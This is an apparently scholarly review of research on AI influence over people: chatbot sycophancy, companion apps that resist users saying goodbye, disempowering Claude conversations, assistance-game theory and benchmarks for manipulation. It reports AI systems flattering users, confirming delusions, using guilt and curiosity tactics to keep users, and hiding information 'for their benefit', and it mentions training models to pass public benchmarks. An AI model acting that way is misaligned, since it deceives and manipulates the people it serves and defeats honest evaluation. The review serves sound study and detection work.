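Ibrahim and colleagues studied how agreeable chatbots affect people's relationships. They ran five main studies with 3,075 people, all using the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. To get neutral replies, they had to add a second step that removed validating language, because the model's ordinary replies already tended towards agreement.

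In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then thought about raising the same problem with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small. The study covered a single conversation, so it doesn't show that the expected effort grows over time.

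The longer study had 1,364 participants. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. The gap was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic chatbot. They also leaned more towards the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family, than users of the neutral one did. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent as much time with other people. The researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

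Ibrahim and colleagues think effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The data fit this, because the drop in satisfaction was associated with the narrower gap between feeling understood by the chatbot and by people. But the same participants reported both over the same three weeks, and the researchers assigned only the chatbot at random, so it is uncertain which caused which.

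In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, well above the third it would get by chance. The people who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

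This looks like evidence that users want sycophancy, and it counts against one of OpenAI's remedies, letting people choose among several personalities. But each conversation lasted only three exchanges, so participants chose before any drawbacks could appear. A separate group, asked what they would want when seeking advice, had rated emotional support as much less important from an AI than from a close friend. Either people don't know what they will value until they try it, or their choice in the moment differs from their considered preference. Almost half of the participants preferred a chatbot that was neutral or argued with them, so a company that tunes a single default to the most popular style would serve them badly.

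### When users say goodbye

OpenAI presented sycophancy as a mistake. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, have a more direct commercial reason to influence people, because most earn money from subscriptions, adverts or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave.

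The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges it sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving with guilt, curiosity or similar tactics in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did so in none of its conversations. The paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but software wrote them, and the average leaves out Flourish's 200.

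De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was slightly cooler in tone than in the first experiment.

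| Reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role play) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

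Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The abstract describes the increase as up to 14 times, but the largest effect measured in time was 82 seconds. The hint of a secret worked best and annoyed people least, so a company that compared these replies in A/B tests would probably keep it, whether it looked at session length or at how many users left.

Curiosity and anger statistically explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not, so people probably didn't stay because they were having a good time. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. One participant told the chatbot it had been "more than enough" while still trying to go.

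The audit of real apps is weaker evidence about why they behave this way. Commercial pressure would explain the contrast with Flourish, but Chai carries adverts and had the lowest rate among the other five apps. A language model can also produce a clingy partner without being rewarded for it, because such characters are common in fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and some users presumably choose a possessive character because they enjoy the drama. Separating these explanations would require knowing how the companies trained their models or which versions they kept after testing.

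Users of companion chatbots report milder pressure too. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people said their companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. When one man told his companion he felt down, its reply cheered him up. It then asked him to say more about how he was feeling and told him it had all the time in the world for him. A good listener also asks questions, so the words alone don't show whether the question was meant to help him or to raise the chatbot's score.

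### Habit and loneliness

An extra minute at the end of a conversation matters more if it helps build a habit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time with it ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

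The researchers did randomly assign the type of chatbot and the type of conversation. People given an expressive voice designed to be emotionally engaging used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people given text. For a given amount of use, the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, which is evidence against the idea that engaging design automatically makes people dependent. But the comparison is flawed because it holds usage constant even though the voice itself increased usage.

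*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or, as a comparison, played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This appears to be the same trial as in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which used Replika, one of the apps that pressed users to stay when they said goodbye. Such pressure may therefore lengthen a visit without creating a habit. That would fit De Freitas and colleagues' observation that companion apps have very long sessions but lose many of their users over time. Participants assigned to a companion may also get less attached than people who seek one out.

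Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that using a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks affected people's emotional well-being no differently than using a neutral or challenging one. So far, trials lasting a few weeks have found small average effects or none, but they provide little evidence about people who use a companion chatbot for years.

### Rare harms in real conversations

A trial with a thousand people can also miss serious harms that are rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. Language models summarised the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

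The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three parts of the definition. For example, they rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion. They also counted conversations with signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

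| What might be distorted | Conversations with signs of actual harm | Users' ratings when there was potential for harm | Users' ratings when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

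The most common severe category was severe potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, about ten of the 12,766 conversations in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies would fall into this category. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in conversations about software (under 1%).

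These rates are approximate. The model that assigned the ratings came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The count of actual harm is probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, Claude usually contributed by agreeing with the user and rarely made things up. In one group of conversations, users' suspicions grew into elaborate stories of surveillance. When they asked whether they were crazy, Claude told them their suspicions were right. In another group, users asked Claude for messages to send word for word to a partner or a date, and some later wrote that the message "wasn't me".

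In most of these conversations, users had asked for the verdicts on their partners or the scripts that they received, and they rarely argued with the answers. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. Someone without time to write a difficult email may welcome the help and agree with every word. This interpretation is less convincing for someone who asks whether they are imagining a conspiracy, because the question only makes sense if they want to know the truth.

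The researchers' method partly explains why the ratings seem to show that people dislike these conversations only once they notice the harm. The researchers recognised distorted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs up. They recognised distorted beliefs by signs that the user had adopted them, and such users would naturally be pleased. Ratings were also above average wherever there was potential for harm, across subjects, and this result is more informative. A developer who trained on those ratings without correction would reward such conversations.

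In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. New Claude models released shortly before June may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

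They also tested one of the scoring models that developers use in training, which was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the scoring model to pick the best from larger and larger samples of those replies. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the samples grew. On these prompts, at least, training with the scoring model would neither have made Claude more disempowering nor corrected the tendency.

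## Can a machine help a person whose goal it does not know?

The machine in the bar game steered people to its own optimum by changing how it responded to them. A machine could steer people to their own optimum in the same way, but it would first have to find out where that is.

### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this problem as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world, and after each step both receive the same reward:

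$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the machine's action, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the machine has only a probability for each possible $\theta$, which it updates as it watches the person act. The two share a single reward, so their goals can't diverge, and the machine's main problem is that it doesn't know $\theta$.

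Suppose a travel assistant can book Ana a morning or an evening train. The right booking is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth −20 because she has to cancel it, and making no booking is worth 0. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability $p$, booking without asking her is worth $10p-20(1-p)$ on average. Asking her always leads to the right booking, but it takes up her time.

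| Chance that the best guess is right | Book now | Ask (question costs 2) | Ask (question costs 12) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

When asking a question loses 2 points, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 93% sure. If Ana is in an important meeting and an interruption loses 12 points, it should never ask, but should book if it is more than 67% sure and otherwise wait.

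This assistant's reward depends on which train Ana originally wanted, so it can't increase that reward by talking her into being happy with the wrong one, as a chatbot trained on ratings could.

### Learning while helping

If Ana's meeting ends in an hour and tickets will still be available, waiting is worth 8 points instead of 0, because the assistant can ask her then. Many systems can't make such a plan, because they settle on a model of what the person wants before acting. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued for learning what the person wants while acting. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and she is at work and can't be reached. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, ask her when she gets home, and then add the filling. It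 can also skip questions that won't affect its plans, and learn from what she does during the task. For example, if it sees her collecting ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

The person can also choose actions that teach the machine. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

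Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. If the person makes two staples, these are worth 1.02 points. The robot learns only that the person prefers staples, estimates that $\theta$ is about 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person instead makes one of each, they earn 0.02 points less, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that making one of each is best whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Designers should therefore expect people to change their behaviour once they know that a machine is learning from it.

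This planning takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to consider what each action might reveal about every possible $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, which simplifies the problem, but it remains hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves it exactly for cases where a single step can settle the machine's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games, and their guaranteed performance approaches about 63% of the best achievable result. But one of the two algorithms is for the person, and real people are unlikely to follow it.

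### Finding the optimum from people's reactions

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, describe a method that needs no list of possible goals. Ratliff and Burden had also worked on the original bar game, and the new machine again responds to the cursor along a straight line. It keeps an estimate $(\hat h,\hat m)$ of the combination that the person likes best, and its line always passes through that estimate:

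$$m=L(h-\hat h)+\hat m$$

In the simplest version, each round has three steps:

1. The machine plays a 10-second trial with a slope of 0, which holds $m$ at $\hat m$, and records the person's average action over the last five seconds.
2. It plays another trial with a slope of 1, so that $m$ moves with the cursor, and records its own average action.
3. It takes the first number as its new $\hat h$ and the second as its new $\hat m$.

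If the estimate is right, the person stays there in both trials, because no other point on either line is better for them. If they move away along a line, they have found a point they prefer, and the machine changes its estimate.

The table applies these steps to the person's cost in the bar game, assuming perfect responses. It starts from (0, 0), where the earlier machine had steered people. In the first round, the machine holds $m$ at 0 and the person moves the cursor to −0.133. The machine then plays $m=h$, and the person moves to 0.2, which brings $m$ to 0.2 as well.

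| After round | $\hat h$ | $\hat m$ | Person's cost at the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 1 | −0.133 | 0.200 | 0.047 |
| 2 | −0.067 | 0.478 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.654 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.723 | 0.0004 |

The estimate approaches (0.1, 0.7), where the person's cost is zero.

This algorithm is very similar to the one that steered people to the machine's optimum. Both tilt a line, measure the person's response and adjust one or two numbers. The steering machine keeps its line running through its own target and turns it until the target is the person's best choice. The helping machine instead moves the point its line runs through until that point is the person's best choice however the line is tilted. A few changes to the update rule would turn one algorithm into the other. A person who sees only a bar or circle changing size may not know whether a smaller one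 was possible.

Isa and colleagues tested the method on 140 people recruited online, who tried to keep a circle as small as possible. In the one-dimensional game, 80 people played ten rounds each, with ten people assigned to each of eight starting estimates. The machine's estimates quickly approached the person's optimum, closely matching the simulations. Another 60 people, 20 per game, played three larger games in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The estimates converged in these games too, although people found the two-dimensional cursor harder and needed 25-second trials.

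These games were easier than the bar game. The cost was $\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2$ (or its equivalent in more dimensions), so the best cursor position was the same whatever the machine did, and the first trial revealed it. Isa and colleagues say that pilot experiments with the costs from their earlier studies also converged, but they don't report the data.

Convergence isn't guaranteed either. For example, with a cost of $\tfrac12h^2+2m^2-1.9hm$, an estimate that starts 0.1 away from the optimum, at (0, 0.1), is more than 0.4 away after three rounds. Moving $\hat m$ only halfway to its new value in each round makes the estimate converge in this case, but a safe step size can't be guaranteed in advance without knowing the person's cost.

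### An assistant that builds houses

Most tasks have far more possible goals than the circle game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The two players share a score, gaining a point for each block either of them correctly places or removes and losing a point for each mistake.

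A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Another method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With this assistant, a simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

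While trying to improve the standard method, the researchers also rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This reward left out the person's actions, so the two goals diverged again. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do more itself.

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a real expert, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had made a mistake in several places and the person removed one or two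 of the wrong blocks, it removed others itself.

The study shows that the method can work with real people in a large game, but the imitator was a weak baseline that had built only about 3% of the house in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with training on human ratings, the method they hope to replace, because they thought it would be hard to apply to Minecraft. The participants also had a fixed blueprint, so the study could not test whether such an assistant would change what people want.

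The training software had the plan of the correct house and could score the assistant against it. Chatbot developers don't have an equivalent plan of what each user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots on written tasks that are hidden from the chatbot, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the chatbot has completed the task. A chatbot that fooled the simulated user without completing the task would still get a low score. This would protect users only to the extent that the written task covers everything they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified the same problem with any incomplete objective.

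### Influencing people for their own benefit

The Minecraft assistant helped mainly by doing part of the work, but a machine can also help by getting the person to act differently. In 2023, Hong, Levine and Dragan tried this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They trained an agent on recordings of people playing together and scored it by how well the team did. The agent combined parts of different recordings into new ways of influencing its partners, and real people played better with it.

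Both players in Overcooked want the same high score, so the influence was almost certainly good for them. In everyday life, as with Diana and her AI personal trainer, somebody has to decide what counts as doing better.

### Mistaking errors for wishes

All of these methods infer what people want from what they do, so they need a model of how people make mistakes. A poor model can be very inaccurate. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated builders, trained only to score well, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The simulated builder they used to train their final assistant combined planning with imitation of real players, and it finished 26% in the same time.

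A common model treats people as noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the better option but often pick the worse one when two options are close in value. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. It learned nothing from the person's actions if it assumed they were random, and if it assumed perfect choices, it couldn't distinguish between the many goals that would have led to the same action.

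Real mistakes often follow a pattern, such as failing to plan ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe a player who uses a key to get closer to a blue gem without first collecting the other keys they will need. A system that assumes people choose only achievable goals can't recognise that the player wants the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model a player who plans a few steps, acts and then plans again. Their system can infer the right goal from a failed plan, so a helper that used it could fetch the missing keys.

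People may also not know what they like until they have tried it, but the basic assistance game assumes they already know. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning what they like. The machine's help improved results for most types of learner when it had the right model of how they learned. When it assumed that they already knew their tastes and made only occasional slips, its help could leave them worse off than no help. Suppose Ana orders tea on her first day in a new office because she is trying each drink on the menu. If a machine takes this as her preference and has tea waiting every morning, she may never find out that she likes the coffee better.

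Better models of human error can't always separate mistakes from wishes, because the same behaviour can fit both, as it did with the party guest who emptied the bowl of potato chips.

### When a helper has reason to hide something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a machine can have reason to keep information from a person even when the two have exactly the same goal. They define an action as interfering with what a person observes if the machine could have taken another action, with the same effects and immediate reward, from which the person would have learned more about the world.

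Sometimes interference is a way of communicating. Suppose a kitchen assistant that can't speak notices that the cream has gone off. If the cook knows that a hidden recipe card means "don't make this", hiding the card is more useful than leaving it in view. Emmons and colleagues show that there is always a best pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its separate actions do.

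An assistant may also hide information to find out what someone wants. Suppose it is booking several trips for Ana and doesn't know whether she prefers quiet or central hotels. In the first city, the quiet hotel is also much cheaper, so if she saw the prices she would choose it whichever kind she preferred. If the assistant hides the prices, her choice shows which kind she prefers, which helps with every later trip. The assistant doesn't need to hide them if she can tell it what she likes, or if she considers what it will learn from her choice, as the person making paperclips did.

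The most troubling reason for an assistant to hide information is that people make mistakes. Suppose Ana is choosing between plan A, worth 8 points to her, and plan B, which is equally likely to be worth 7 or 1. When she thinks two options differ by $d$ points, she picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^d)$, a standard model of noisy choice. If she sees B's true value, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when it is 7 and almost never when it is 1, losing 0.14 points on average. If the assistant hides the value, she treats B as worth 4, chooses wrongly only 1.8% of the time, and loses 0.07 points on average.

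Hiding the information halves her loss, so an assistant that shared her goal would do it. Many people would object to being treated this way even if it worked, and it works only if the assistant is right about her mistakes. If she sometimes chooses plan B for a good reason that the assistant has missed, hiding the information will harm her.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, although they will be less certain. Users of a real assistant seldom know its policy, so Ana might not realise that the assistant had hidden the hotel prices on purpose.

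### Changing wants and several users

Assistance games usually treat $\theta$ as fixed. If the machine's help changes what someone wants, as Bob's system did, the shared reward no longer determines whether the machine should serve their old wants or their new ones. A machine that assumes $\theta$ can't change may also mistake a change it caused for evidence of what the person wanted all along.

A machine that serves several people has to combine their wants, which gives those people a reason to mislead it. Suppose Ana and Ben share a speaker that plays the genre with the highest total value to them. Ana values rock at 5, jazz at 4 and pop at 0, while Ben values rock at 0, jazz at 4 and pop at 5. Jazz wins with a total of 8. If Ana falsely claims that rock is worth 10 to her, rock wins, and the value she gets rises from 4 to 5 while Ben's falls from 4 to 0.

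Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting also apply to these games, so such tactics are hard to rule out. They study a version in which people show their preferences by making choices before the machine acts. This discourages lying, because people who lie have to choose things they don't want. If Ana had to give up more than a point's worth of enjoyment to make her claim about rock convincing, she would do better to be honest.

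### Keeping a person's options open

A machine could also help people without working out what they want. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose that it should increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly the range of outcomes that the person can bring about. A standard definition is the largest amount of information that the person's action $A$ can carry about the next state $S'$:

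$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

If every action has a predictable result, this is just the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

One example has four doors. A robot that tries to infer which door a person wants may open the wrong one. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens doors B and C. Also opening door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C, would not increase empowerment. Opening B and C raises the number of places the person can reach from one to three, counting where they already are, and raises their empowerment from 0 to 1.58 bits.

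This approach has two advantages over inferring goals. It still works if the person's true goal is missing from the machine's list, and the machine has no direct reason to change what people want, because empowerment doesn't depend on their preferences.

Early versions measured empowerment only one step ahead, so they could miss the value of a key that opens a door later. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the measure to several steps. More fundamentally, empowerment gives the same weight to an outcome nobody wants as to one somebody needs. Helping people also often means closing off options. For example, adding apples to a pie helps someone who wants an apple pie, but the pie can then no longer become a cherry pie.

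People also sometimes limit their own options on purpose. If Ana deletes the video app so that she can't open it at midnight, a machine that maximises her empowerment has a reason to reinstall it.

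## How can unwanted influence be detected?

Ana would notice if a machine reinstalled an app she had deleted. She would find it much harder to notice that a feed had slowly changed her tastes, or that a chatbot had left out the arguments its sponsor disliked. Researchers look for this kind of influence in what machines write, how people change, how platforms respond to test inputs, and records of people's choices. Some have also built tools that warn users during a conversation.

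### Reading what the machine writes

The easiest method is to send a chatbot a fixed set of prompts and count the manipulative replies. Such a test, called a benchmark, needs no human participants or access to the model's inner workings. There are usually too many replies for people to read, so another language model, called a judge, does the counting.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled 660 prompts meant to provoke six "dark patterns", a web design term for features that trick or pressure users. They sent the prompts to 14 models and had three models judge the replies. The last column of the table shows how well the judges agreed with human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

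| Dark pattern | What counts | Share of replies | Judges' agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Writing something dangerous or misleading | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Posing as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
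| Sycophancy | Being untruthful to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The judges were reliable on harmful text but much less reliable on sneaking, the most common pattern. The shares also don't describe everyday use. One of the user-retention prompts is from someone who has had a rough day and "could really use a friend right now", so a kind reply may count as a dark pattern. All 14 models are several generations old.

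In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected real users' messages to ChatGPT that had led older models to break one of nine rules, such as those against flattering users or posing as a substitute for human company. Language models rewrote other user messages to make violations more likely, and these make up two-thirds of the final 969. Among the 26 models tested, Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks, compared with 67.3% for Grok-3, from 19 months earlier. Because the researchers chose messages likely to cause violations, these rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often ordinary replies break the rules.

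A developer can also train a model to pass a public benchmark without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Huang and colleagues therefore kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra, which both came out after the main prompts became public, had the lowest violation rates on the secret set too, so their good results aren't limited to the published prompts.

Other benchmarks simulate the user as well. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models each hold 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user. A private instruction gave the tested model its main objective, and the judge read the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. Higher manipulation scores went with less resistance from the simulated user (a correlation of −0.89). Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found no such consistent link among real people.

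The correlation in *CogManip* is probably so high partly because it compares 65 averages, each covering 200 conversations, and averaging removes most individual variation. In addition, versions of GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. Simulated users may also affect the tested model's behaviour, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in synthetic conversations than in real ones.

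### Where judges go wrong

Human raters often disagree about manipulation, so it is hard to say what a judge should aim for. In Shen and colleagues' study, two trained raters using a five-point scale gave the same score to only 6 of 17 conversations. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers checked 24 pieces of AI writing for sycophancy, and their agreement score was only 0.11. That score exaggerates their disagreement because it corrects for chance agreement, which was high because they marked most of the pieces as sycophantic.

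Subtle manipulation is even harder to detect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studied a chatbot made to use 17 tactics in an understated way. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of its replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49), while a language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The *DarkBench* judges probably did better because they had to recognise six broad patterns in replies to prompts meant to elicit them.

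Even a fairly accurate judge is of limited use when manipulation is rare. In *MentalManip* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo missed 127 of 399 dialogues labelled manipulative and wrongly flagged 73 of the 184 labelled non-manipulative. If a judge with these error rates screened 10,000 conversations, 100 of them manipulative, it would catch about 68 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 3,930 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Newer judges are presumably better, but one that classified 95% of each kind correctly would still wrongly flag 495 conversations while catching 95 manipulative ones.

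A judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect what the chatbot left out. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, any single book description might look like honest advice, but an auditor could find the slant by comparing the chatbot's descriptions of many books.

### Comparing people with those left out of a change

Benchmarks measure what a machine does, but finding out whether it changes people requires a baseline. For example, a video platform could introduce a new ranking, keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old one, and ask both groups whether they prefer short clips to longer videos.

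| Group | Prefer short clips in January | Prefer short clips in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ranking | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Held back on the old ranking | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

The new ranking caused only 5 points of the 15-point shift in the first row, so reading that row alone would overstate its effect. The people who never saw the new ranking still shifted by 10 points, perhaps because short clips were in fashion or because they had less free time. Random assignment matters because it makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. If users had chosen their own ranking, those who chose the new one might already have been losing patience with long videos.

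The precision of the estimate also depends on how many people answer. With 1,000 answers per group in June, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. With 200 per group, it runs from about −5 to 15, so the platform couldn't tell whether the ranking had any effect.

This comparison measures the new ranking against the old one. The old ranking may have caused some of the 10-point shift, and measuring that would require a third group with, for example, a chronological feed. An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the new ranking turned 10% of users towards short clips and another 10% away from them, the overall share would stay the same even though a fifth of users had changed.

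An induced shift isn't necessarily unwanted, either. Some of the users who came to prefer short clips may be glad they did. The platform would have to ask them to find out, but people may approve of a change because they have already changed, as with Bob and his conspiracy videos.

### Testing a platform from outside

An outside auditor usually can't assign a platform's users to groups, but may be able to test how its algorithm treats different inputs. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating Algorithmic Filtering on Social Media*, propose an audit for rules that require a platform to treat certain inputs alike. For example, a rule might forbid it to show more diet content to people who seem unhappy with their weight. The auditor would then:

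1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the protected respect, such as two accounts with the same history except that one has lingered on posts about body image.
2. Have the platform's algorithm produce a feed for each.
3. Test whether the feeds differ enough to lead a very impressionable user, who draws conclusions from everything in the feed, to different beliefs.

If even this user would reach the same conclusions from both feeds, more sceptical users should too. The auditor needs to see only the algorithm's inputs and outputs, so the platform can keep its code secret.

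A simpler version of the test counts posts. Suppose 5 of the 50 posts shown to the first account are about dieting, compared with 20 of the 50 shown to the second. If the algorithm treated both accounts alike and picked each post independently, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand audits.

Such an audit can show that a platform treats people differently, but it misses influence that affects everyone equally. If the algorithm showed both accounts 20 diet posts, the audit would detect no difference. The audit also compares only feeds, so it doesn't measure how real users respond to them. Scripted accounts don't develop new habits as Ana would.

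Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how far a platform is able to change its users' behaviour. Let $U$ be the set of users and $z(u)$ the data that describe user $u$ at present, such as what they click or buy. Let $F$ be the set of changes the platform could make, and $z_f(u)$ the data that the same user would produce after change $f$. The platform's performative power is

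$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

A platform's influence over its users can be measured as the average distance between what they do now and what they would do after the platform made the change that affects them most. Nobody can test every possible change, but an experiment with any one of them gives a lower bound, because the largest possible effect is at least as large as the effect of that change.

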